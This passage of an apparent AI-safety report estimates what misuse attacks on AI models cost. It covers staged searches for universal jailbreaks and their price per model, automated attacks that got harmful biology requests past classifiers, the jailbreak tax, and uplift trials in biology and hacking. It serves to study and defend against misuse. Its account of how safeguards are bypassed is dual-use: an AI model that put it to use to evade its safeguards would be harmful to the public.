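Later work at Anthropic shows how quickly such a result can become outdated. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an automated attack developed by AISI researchers to test the company's deployed classifiers. On three Claude models, the attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifiers. These classifiers may have differed from those in the January test, and Anthropic may have strengthened them since. Still, people had searched for 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and within months a different search method succeeded, which an estimate based on the old method would not have accounted for.

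### FAR.AI's price per jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, automates the search for jailbreaks to avoid adding up hours of human work that aren't comparable. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, which ran tests in June and July 2026, it collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks that can form more than 100 million combinations. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly across the main types of attack. One experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand.

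FAR.AI tested in three stages because testing every combination on every harmful request would have cost too much. The full set had 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

1. Each combination faced eight requests per domain and advanced in any domain where it worked on at least half of them.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that domain, again with a pass mark of half.
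3. Those that passed faced all 72 requests, and counted as universal in that domain if they worked on at least 75%.

An AI model graded the answers for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. FAR.AI compared 600 of its grades with human judgements. The grader counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than the grader's count, and the cost of finding one is probably lower.

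The headline price is the total spent on a model during the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found.

| Model | Found in 1,000 random combinations | Found in 500 expert choices | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

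The average is simple, but it doesn't quite answer an attacker's question. If most of the 63 finds were small variations on one idea, the attacker would be looking for one weakness, not 63, and the first find would take longer than the average suggests. An appendix therefore estimates what a sensible attacker would spend before finding the first one. It imagines a shorter process, with a cheap screening test and then a full confirmation:

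*cost = price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried × duplicate factor*

The price per query comes from the developer's charges. Every combination gets eight screening queries. Only those that pass go on to the full test, which brings their total to 103. If a share *s* passes, the average is

*8 + s × (103 − 8)*

The 103 comes from a statistical calculation in which the attacker wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a jailbreak that works only 75% of the time, and at least an 80% chance of accepting one that works 85% of the time. The third term is the number of combinations the attacker tries for each one that passes both tests. The last term raises the cost when the successful combinations share many parts, and is 1 when they have nothing distinctive in common.

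Suppose that for a hypothetical model a query costs two cents, 10% of combinations pass the screen, one in 50 of all combinations is universal, and the duplicate factor is 2. Each combination then takes 17.5 queries on average, so the search takes 17.5 × 50 × 2 = 1,750 queries and costs $35. Without the screen, it would take 10,300 queries and cost $206.

With this method, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model. An attacker who skips the screen would pay roughly five to eleven times as much. The exact amounts depend heavily on the settings. Changing only the number of screening queries moves Grok 4.5's median across domains from $122 to $925. But the models' ranking stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI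 tried.

The simple averages caused some confusion when FAR.AI published the results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the launch announcement, gives the price of a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain as $24, while the appendix gives $206. The announcement also reports that an attack costing $58 worked in every domain, although the technical paper reports no universal jailbreak for biology. A safety case should use the corrected figures, and only those for the domain it covers.

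The search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Their bound, about $14,200 in every domain, comes from the rule of three and assumes that such a jailbreak exists. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same bound in biology, which suggests that it mostly reflects the size of the search. The bound doesn't show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally well protected, or that a bigger search would fail.

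### What the dollar figures leave out

The prices include query charges but not the cost of building the tools, writing and checking the requests, or paying the person who runs the search. FAR.AI says that for anyone without its tools, the figures show only which models are harder to break, not an absolute price.

The expert's results show how much this omission matters. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. An attacker with that expert's knowledge would need to try only one or two combinations, so query charges would be tiny and the main cost would be the expert's time. Two hours at $250 an hour would cost $500, more than either headline price.

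The red-teamer did not tune the 500 combinations to a particular model, so a determined attacker might do better. The expert and the random search succeeded in much the same places, which suggests that expertise mostly helps an attacker exploit weak spots faster.

FAR.AI also left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, which it says are particularly effective against the best-protected models but too expensive to run across the whole test. The $14,000 bound therefore excludes the attacks most likely to work on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders have since also tested Fable 5 through a bounty.

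FAR.AI and AISI both tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, which allows a rough comparison. In the week of 29 June, FAR.AI tried known attacks from a fixed collection, both at random and with expert guidance, and found no universal jailbreak. AISI's experts had earlier developed one for cyber misuse in six hours. Both results could be right, because OpenAI changed the safeguards between the two tests. Even without those changes, the results would not contradict each other, because AISI's experts could adapt their attacks to what they saw, while FAR.AI was limited to its collection.

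The low prices also affect developers with strong safeguards, because attackers can use Grok 4.5 instead for any job it can do.

### Counting computation

Another way to compare attacks is to count the computation they require. Computer security has a similar measure, the work factor, for the computational effort needed to break a system. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to jailbreaks by counting floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs when it runs a model.

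Generating text takes roughly *2·N·L* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model and *L* is the number of tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion operations for a 250-token answer. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the total operations an attack uses against the share of harmful requests that succeed. The plot resembles an evasion cost curve, with computation in place of hours. They summarise the curve by the average computation used per request by the time half of the requests have succeeded.

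One study tested ten small open models, with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, using three attack methods and at most ten steps per request. In one family of models, the most computation-heavy method needed 20 trillion operations against the smallest model and 400 trillion against the largest, a 20-fold increase. The lightest method needed 8 trillion and 23 trillion, an increase by a factor of 2.8. An attacker can choose the lightest method, so the smaller increase is the useful measure of the improvement. A report that averaged the methods, or tested only the heaviest one, would greatly overstate how much harder the larger model is to attack.

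The computation needed to get past a single model's safeguards also varied by about a factor of five between types of harm. The model had received extra safety training, which protected most against harassment, misinformation and general harm. Attackers seeking help with cybercrime or with chemical and biological weapons had more success per unit of computation against this model than against the version without the training. As with AISI's five hours and ten minutes, an average over all types of harm would hide the results for the harms that a safety case addresses.

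These measurements are better for comparing models than for estimating the price of an attack. A high-end AI chip can perform 400 trillion operations in a few seconds at most, which costs well under a cent at the rate Wei and colleagues paid, too little to deter an attacker. The people who build and run the attack are likely to cost much more, and the operation count does not include their work. Ehghaghi and colleagues also note that they did not test closed frontier models or attacks that adapt to a particular defence.

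*Fair ASR* (2026) argues that a single total combines resources that limit attackers in different ways, and that outsiders generally can't find out how much computation a closed model uses. It instead compares attacks by the number of calls they make to the target model. An attacker can run calculations privately for as long as the money lasts, but every call to the target gives the developer a chance to notice and ban them. It would be sensible for a safety case to report calls, computation and labour separately, since an attacker may run out of one long before the others.

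### Whether a jailbroken model answers as well

Getting an answer isn't the same as getting a good one. A jailbreak can distract or confuse the model, and researchers call the resulting loss of quality the jailbreak tax. If the unguarded model scores *a* on a test and the jailbroken model scores *b*, the tax is

*t = (a − b) / a*

If the same loss applies to an attack, the expected cost per success rises from *c / p* to *c / (p·(1 − t))*. For Irregular's cryptography challenge, at $224 per success, a tax of 10% would raise the cost to about $249 and a tax of 90% to $2,240. A developer might therefore hope that a jailbroken model would be much less useful to an attacker.

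*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) gave some support for this. It reported losses of up to 91%, though some methods caused almost none. More successful jailbreaks did not consistently cause larger or smaller losses. Losses were also no smaller in larger models, based on a comparison of Meta's LLaMA 3.1 at 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

A year later, Zhu and colleagues got a different result for stronger models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and asked harmless biology questions to measure accuracy safely. For each jailbreak, they tried ten phrasings of the question and kept the best result, as an attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as possible, lost 7.7% on average and only 2% with the automated attack that had evaded the classifiers.

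The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Zhu and colleagues used newer models and took most of their jailbreaks from people who had attacked real safeguards, whereas earlier work relied mainly on academic methods. Trying ten ways of asking also recovers some of the lost quality. They attribute the trend to stronger models coping better with the complications a jailbreak introduces. They tested only one company's models but expect the trend to hold for other companies' models.

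Some evidence suggests that jailbreaks still reduce a model's performance. Zhu and colleagues found larger losses on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of an Opus 4.6 variant without refusal training by 40% on average. Small losses that accumulate over many steps could explain this. If a model lost 7.7% of its chance of success at each of ten steps, its chance of completing all ten would fall by 55%. The main results also come from multiple-choice questions, which an impaired model can sometimes answer correctly by guessing.

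For hacking, the agent result is probably more relevant, but even a 40% loss would raise the $224 only to about $373, which wouldn't stop an attacker who could afford the jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on a loss of quality in a safety case unless they have measured it for the particular model, jailbreak and task. Without that measurement, the cautious assumption is that a jailbroken model is as capable as the unguarded version.

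## How much the model helps a person: uplift trials

Even if a jailbroken model answers at full quality, an attack may still depend on a person who can use the answers. On AISI's simulated networks the model did all the work, so testers could price an attack from the computing bill. In a laboratory, someone has to handle the equipment, notice when something has gone wrong and know what to ask about it. The four-part formula counts this labour as hours times a wage, but automated runs don't measure the hours or the skill level that sets the wage. An uplift trial estimates both by comparing people who use the model with people who don't.

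Knowledge tests are a poor substitute for uplift trials. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, models quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind and clearly outscored human experts. Once every new model scores near the top, the test can't show which models would help an attacker. Anthropic argues that a useful test involves real people and compares the model with the easiest alternative, the internet.

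### Designing a trial

The participants should resemble the attacker in the risk model. Complete beginners may not recognise a wrong answer, so a trial with them can show little uplift from a model that would save a trained biologist weeks. Experts may manage the task with or without help, which also makes the uplift look small. Paid volunteers at any skill level probably give up sooner than an attacker motivated by a cause.

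The comparison group usually has the internet but no AI models. Such a group is getting harder to arrange because search engines now include AI summaries. If participants in it secretly use a model, the measured uplift shrinks. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much less capable. To isolate the effect of one release, a developer would need to give the comparison group an older or downloadable model.

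A trial's time limit can make uplift look large or hide it. Suppose people need five weeks for a task with the model and ten without it. If the trial ends after seven weeks, everyone with the model succeeds and everyone else fails. If it ends after twelve, both groups succeed, and a trial that recorded only successes would show no uplift, even though the model halved the time the task took.

A safe proxy task must require the same skills as the harmful task it replaces. Written plans are cheap to test, but they don't test manual skill or the ability to obtain materials, so a model that writes well may look more useful than it would be in practice. Laboratory work with harmless organisms is more realistic but costs far more.

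The designer also has to define success. Counting only completed tasks matches what an attacker needs but ignores participants who completed most of the steps. Partial credit detects smaller effects, but it can show a large improvement in plans that would all fail.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest and longest laboratory trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the results apply more to unguarded models than to released products.

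Participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They were given five tasks that represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The laboratory was fully equipped, but participants got no instructions and no teaching except on safety, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

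The main measure was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 0.025 |

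Only nine people completed the core sequence, and five of them had no access to a model. The difference in cell growth was statistically significant only among people who attended at least 35 sessions. Leaving out dropouts can bias a comparison if the model affects who drops out, but almost equal numbers dropped out of each group.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. The estimated improvement on a typical task was 1.42 times, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the AI models helped at all. They had not originally planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the group with AI models for 21 of them.

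The participants' accounts suggest why the help was modest. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to do the steps by hand. Between the second week and the last, people with models lost confidence in them, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped. In the DNA task, the models often proposed wrong sequences and materials, errors a novice can't easily spot. Lack of skill with the models may also have limited the help, since everyone had only four hours of training and 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image. However, heavier users did no better at growing cells.

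Models helped much more with tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several models worked on eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and on some sets they beat experts. The two trials used some of the same models, so most of the difference in uplift probably comes from the tasks.

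### What a trial of this size can miss

Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. About 75 people in each group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The work turned out to be much harder than they had expected or their pilot tests had indicated, and they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

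The number of people a trial needs in each group is roughly

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²*

where *p₀* and *p₁* are the success rates without and with the model. The 1.96 is for the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 is for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the trial's power). For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, this gives

*7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.0044 ≈ 320*

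or 640 people in total, more than four times as many as took part. A one-sided test, which Hong and colleagues used, would need about 250 in each group. Detecting a 1.42-fold improvement from the same starting point would take about 1,500 in each group with the two-sided test.

At 156 hours each, 640 people would spend about 100,000 hours in the laboratory. Paying them an assumed wage of $20 an hour would cost $2 million, before equipment and staff. A trial with an easier proxy task would be cheaper, since detecting a doubling in the success rate from 30% to 60% takes only about 40 people in each group. But a model that helps with an easy task may not help with the hard step that stops real attackers.

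A developer therefore can't treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that a model gives no uplift. A cautious safety case would use the top of the interval, 2.62, and apply it only to models and users like those in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project.

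### Developers' trials on written plans

Trials that grade written plans can be smaller, because each participant gets a score rather than just a pass or a fail. But few developers publish such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for only Anthropic, out of seven companies.

Anthropic reported that trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4, its May 2025 document on the model's tests and safeguards. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

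The control group scored 25% on average, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Claude Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic divided each model group's score by the control score and reported an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had reached 1.53. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant extra risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out needing the stricter protections of its third safety level. That caution seems right for such small groups. The ratio would have been 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5%, and in a group of ten, one person scoring 25 points lower would have brought the average down to that.

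No model could have reached the upper limit, a ratio of 5, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative limit was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was also impossible to reach, since the largest possible difference was 0.75. A developer should check that the control group's score is low enough for a model to reach the limit.

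By April 2026 Anthropic was testing people with far more training. For Claude Mythos Preview, it gave PhD biologists with no weapons background 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
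| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the average number of failures was well above 1.8, the threshold below which Anthropic would have called the result notable. The Opus 4.6 group did worse than the group with the older Opus 4.5. With ten people in each group, that difference could be due to chance, and the Opus 4.5 group could also spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

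The last row may matter most for cost because the model working alone did about as well, on average, as biologists working with it. Five runs are not many, but they suggest that an attacker might not need to pay a biologist for this part of the planning. Carrying out the protocol is a separate cost, and Anthropic stresses that doing so is hard even for experts.

In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Anthropic describes no control group for this trial, so the estimate of uplift is the graders' opinion, not a measured difference.

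In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons, but not new ones. It called this a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models. A trial with ten people in each group is unlikely to settle a decision that close. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, urges Anthropic to scale up its tests with people and to commission independent risk assessments.

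### Trials of hacking

Randomised trials of attackers' skills are rarer in cybersecurity. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, report one that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and people with technical backgrounds. Only half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants worked on three attack chains, each a series of exercises leading from initial access to a final goal.

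Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants, but most of the estimates were not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave novices some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, rather than making them better at every step.

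Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither difference is statistically significant, and both figures exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker participants finish slowly who would otherwise have failed, the comparison would understate how much time it saved the others.

The models in this trial kept their safeguards. Half of the people with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The result therefore combines the models' usefulness with the effect of their refusals. A developer who added a separate evasion cost to it would count part of that cost twice.

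Other evidence is less direct. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it, the reverse of RAND's pattern. But the organiser, Hack The Box, sells security training, and it did not assign AI to teams at random, so the teams may have differed in other ways. On the defensive side, *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) reports that non-experts became significantly better at detecting intrusions when they worked with a language model.

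Uplift trials are scarce partly because they are expensive. RAND's trial had 157 participants, who were given eight hours for the harder challenges. A trial of the same size with specialists at $250 an hour would cost more than $300,000 for their time alone, and that many specialists might be hard to find. Smaller trials are difficult too. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that such studies can take months to plan and run.

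### Results that age before publication

Models change faster than researchers can run and publish an uplift trial. GPT-5 came out during Hong and colleagues' trial, and by the time they published in February 2026, the models their participants had mostly used were no longer the best available.

RAND's trial became outdated even faster. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Claude models run commands on a computer. Using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process froze. One model also used progress left by another, so some runs may have been easier than a fresh start.

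The trial measured how much a chatbot helps a person hack, but a few months later, hacking with AI required little work from the person. A larger sample would have made the result more precise, but not more relevant. People also get better at using a tool, so a result can become outdated even when the model stays the same.

Evaluators can time people once instead of repeating a trial for every model. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its narrow cyber tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then tests each new model alone and estimates the length of task, measured in human time, that the model can complete with 80% success. This method is quick to update and shows how much expert labour a model could replace, but it doesn't measure what a person and a model can do together. AISI also limits each run to 2.5 million tokens for consistency, and says this limit understates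 what the models can do.

In laboratory biology, people still have to do the physical work, so automated runs are a less complete substitute for uplift trials, and the trials are still worth repeating.

### From a trial result to a cost

The simplest way to convert uplift into dollars is to multiply the hours saved by the wage. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. If each day was one four-hour session, they saved 24 hours, or $480 at $20 an hour. The true saving is probably smaller, because participants worked on several tasks at once.

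This method misses any benefit other than saved time. In a workplace trial by AISI, people with AI scored 25% more points across four tasks, but the difference in time was not statistically significant, so counting only hours would have valued the help at about zero.

In a trial that measures success rates, the cost per success includes the time of people who failed, just as it includes failed runs. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial attended an average of 37 sessions, so the 76 people without models spent about 11,250 hours on five successes, or 2,250 hours each. At $20 an hour, that is $45,000 of labour per success. The figure for the group with models was about $57,000, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the models' effect on the core sequence ran from 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate of the group without them. At the top of that range, the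 labour cost per success with models would be about $17,000.

Clymer and colleagues' novice has a budget of up to $30,000. That would cover $17,000 of hired labour but not $45,000, so we can't tell from the trial whether the models bring the work within this budget. Neither labour figure includes the laboratory, the materials, or the risk that one of a dozen hired people goes to the police.

Reducing the skill an attack requires can matter more than reducing the hours. Suppose an attack takes a specialist four hours at $250 an hour, and a novice with an agent can do it in one hour at $20, plus $20 for computation. The cost falls from $1,000 to $40. For a novice who could not hire a specialist, the change is larger than the $960 saving, because the attack was previously impossible.

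The same calculation applies to expert help that nobody has timed. Specialists who tested Mythos Preview told Anthropic that it could compress weeks of reading across several fields into one session. Two weeks of a specialist's time at $250 an hour would cost $20,000. But an attacker may find a cheaper specialist, or none willing to do the work, and an uplift trial can't measure what that labour would cost on a criminal market.

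## Markets and labour that cannot be observed

An uplift trial can measure the hours an attacker needs, but not what a criminal charges for them. Nor can it measure the price of anything the attacker buys ready-made, such as a stolen account, a jailbreak or an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw). People trade these things privately. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of the exploit trade, quotes a broker whose first rule was never to discuss prices in public.

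A developer could buy a few of these goods to learn the price, but the purchase may be a crime, and it funds the sellers and encourages them to produce more. Herley and Florêncio (2009), in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, reviewed the main studies of underground markets and found that, for legal, ethical and practical reasons, none had documented a single completed sale. Estimates therefore rely on substitutes for the real price, and it matters whether each is likely to be too high or too low.

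### Brokers' price lists

Brokers buy exploits for unknown flaws, or zero-days, and sell them mostly to governments. A few publish what they will pay. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit, up to $5 million for Android and up to $3 million for the Chrome browser, according to the trade publication SC Media. The news site ForkLog reports the same top prices for phones in 2026.

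These figures are far too high for most attacks. Crowdfense's payouts start at $10,000, and it pays the top sums only for complete chains of exploits that nobody else has. Ablon and Bogart found that most exploits on the government market sold for $50,000 to $100,000, and that sellers often exaggerated their prices to people who might publish them. Prices for phone exploits are also a poor guide to the cost of attacking company networks. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, which surveyed public lists as of early 2026, notes that Crowdfense pays much less for flaws in edge devices, the equipment at the boundary of a network. Many attackers don't need a zero-day. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* observes that even mature military and intelligence hacking units mainly use known exploits.

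The lists may understate the price of the rarest exploits, because they show what a broker pays, and the customer pays more. One firm told Ablon and Bogart that it charged three to five times the list prices of Zerodium, another broker. SecurityWeek reports that when Operation Zero advertised $20 million, its chief executive said competitors were probably paying more than the prices on their outdated lists.

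### Bug bounties

Bounty payments are better documented, because the companies that pay them often publish the totals. ForkLog reports that Google paid out about $17 million in 2025 and that its record payment for an Android exploit chain was $605,000, in 2022, which is about an eighth of Crowdfense's top price for Android. *Examine Your Assumptions* reports that researchers earned $1.29 million for 47 zero-days at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest held in May 2026, or about $27,000 per zero-day.

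Bounties understate what an attacker would pay. Many programmes require only a description of the flaw, while an attacker wants code that works every time. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) separates four goods that people tend to confuse, each with its own price: the defect, a building block for an exploit, a full chain, and access to a target. Researchers may also accept less money for a sale that is legal and good for their reputation. Ablon and Bogart cite an estimate that government and criminal buyers pay about ten times as much as bounty programmes.

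Jailbreak bounties have the same bias. If a company offers $20,000 and nobody claims it, perhaps nobody has a jailbreak, or perhaps those who have one think it is worth more.

### Salaries in legal security work

Another method is to estimate what an exploit costs to make, without using market prices. Ablon and Bogart had records of more than 200 exploits that one group built between 2002 and 2016. After finding a flaw, the group took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit, with a range of 1 to 955 days. Exploit developers said in interviews that finding the flaw took about a month on average. These times convert to 15.7 working days for building and 21.5 for finding.

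Ablon and Bogart assumed a salary of $150,000 and added 40% for the employer's other costs, which comes to about $805 per working day. The labour for one exploit then costs

*(21.5 + 15.7) × $805 ≈ $29,900*

or about 297 hours at $101 an hour. They call this a floor, because it leaves out equipment and every search that finds nothing. If the team had one fruitless month for each successful search, the cost would rise to about $47,000. The floor is also well below the $50,000 to $100,000 that most exploits sold for, so buyers were paying for scarcity as well as labour.

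These salaries are from about 2016, and the estimate depends heavily on them. At the $500,000 salary Google DeepMind assumed for its own specialists, the same work would cost about $71,000. Legal pay can also overstate or understate criminal pay. An expert with a good job will probably want extra money for the risk of prison. A talented programmer in a country with few security jobs may work for much less than an American salary, because the alternative, Hui and Zhou's *U₀*, is worth less.

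More recently, AI has cut the cost of finding flaws, which was more than half of the labour in RAND's calculation. *Examine Your Assumptions* reports that in June 2026 the start-up depthfirst found 21 unknown flaws in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for about $1,000 of computation. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes tests on one critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. An earlier model ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. One model found it in July for $43, and another run in September found it for about $4.

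Both companies sell automated security testing, and neither figure includes staff time or the work of building an exploit. But if finding flaws now costs almost nothing, RAND's lower bound falls from $29,900 to about $12,700, before any savings on the rest of the work.

### Advertisements on criminal forums

Advertised prices at least come from the relevant market. The Russian security company BI.ZONE gave its latest price ranges in August 2026, according to CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026). Exploits for known flaws in web applications cost $500 to $10,000, or less if the seller is willing to sell to many buyers. Zero-day exploits for corporate equipment start at $50,000 and can exceed $100,000.

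Herley and Florêncio explain why such prices are hard to interpret. They studied accounts of the chat channels where criminals traded stolen card numbers in the 2000s. Buyers could not tell honest sellers from "rippers", who took the money and delivered nothing, so they offered everyone less and the better sellers went elsewhere. Economists call this a market for lemons.

Their example shows what this does to a price. A stolen card number is worth $35 to a buyer on average, allowing for the bank's fraud checks, but sellers ask only $3.50. Suppose buyers want to double their money to make the risk worthwhile. If *q* is the share of sellers who cheat, then

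*$35 × (1 − q) = 2 × $3.50*

and *q* is 80%. A buyer pays $3.50 five times to get one working card, so the real price is $17.50. This is the expected cost per success again, with dishonest sellers in place of failed runs.

An advertised price may therefore be higher than what buyers actually pay, because nobody has to buy at that price and overpriced offers stay visible longest. It may also be much lower than the cost of getting something that works, because some sellers cheat. Newer forums often hold payments in escrow and rate their sellers, which should reduce cheating, but outsiders don't know by how much. Asking prices for stolen accounts also vary widely. In a 2008 survey that Herley and Florêncio reproduce, bank account logins were priced from $10 to $1,000. A developer estimating what it costs an attacker to replace a banned account could easily face a range that wide.

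BI.ZONE has since tried to check whether the advertised flaws exist. It examined zero-day advertisements from January to October 2026, and could look for a matching public description for 70% of them. By November, 77% of those had none, according to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026). Most of the flaws could be real and still secret, or the sellers could have made them up. RAND's data can't show which is true. Outsiders discovered only about 6% of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical year, so even if every advertisement was honest, most of the flaws would probably still be secret by November.

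The visible market is also shrinking. Exploit offers fell from 18% of forum advertisements in 2025 to 13% in 2026, which BI.ZONE attributes to the closure of large forums and a move to private channels. One zero-day offer closed within six hours. If the best exploits sell privately, the remaining advertisements are poor evidence of what they cost.

Skilled labour is even less visible. Herley and Florêncio describe a two-tier economy in which capable criminals form gangs with people they trust and share the profits, while beginners and cheats trade in the open. If so, openly advertised wages are mostly those of the lower tier. Using them to price an expert's time underestimates the cost of an attack, at least for a newcomer who has no way to meet the experts.

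### Court records and threat intelligence

Court records have an advantage over advertisements, because a prosecutor may show that money changed hands. But they cover only people who got caught, often years after the deal. If careful sellers charge more and get caught less, court records will make skilled work look cheaper than it is. Leaks and news reports sometimes reveal other completed sales, though these are seldom typical. Ablon and Bogart mention reports that the FBI paid about $1 million for a way to unlock one iPhone, and suggest that urgency raised the price.

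Threat-intelligence reports mostly count attacks and give no prices. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) summarises one from Google, which recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Attacks using zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month. The counts are minimums, since Google can't record an attack that nobody noticed. They probably also make attackers look less skilled than they are, because the most skilled are the hardest to detect.

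Counts can still be a useful check on prices. BI.ZONE reports that exploit prices have stayed level, which it attributes to the AI tools it knows of being unable to write a finished, working exploit yet, so attackers still have to buy from specialists. That explanation was already doubtful in August. *Examine Your Assumptions* says that in May Google had documented the first confirmed case of attackers using a zero-day exploit written by AI. Level prices and more attacks could mean that supply and demand are growing together, or a range as wide as $50,000 to $100,000 could be hiding a large fall in price.

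### Holding back the best jailbreaks

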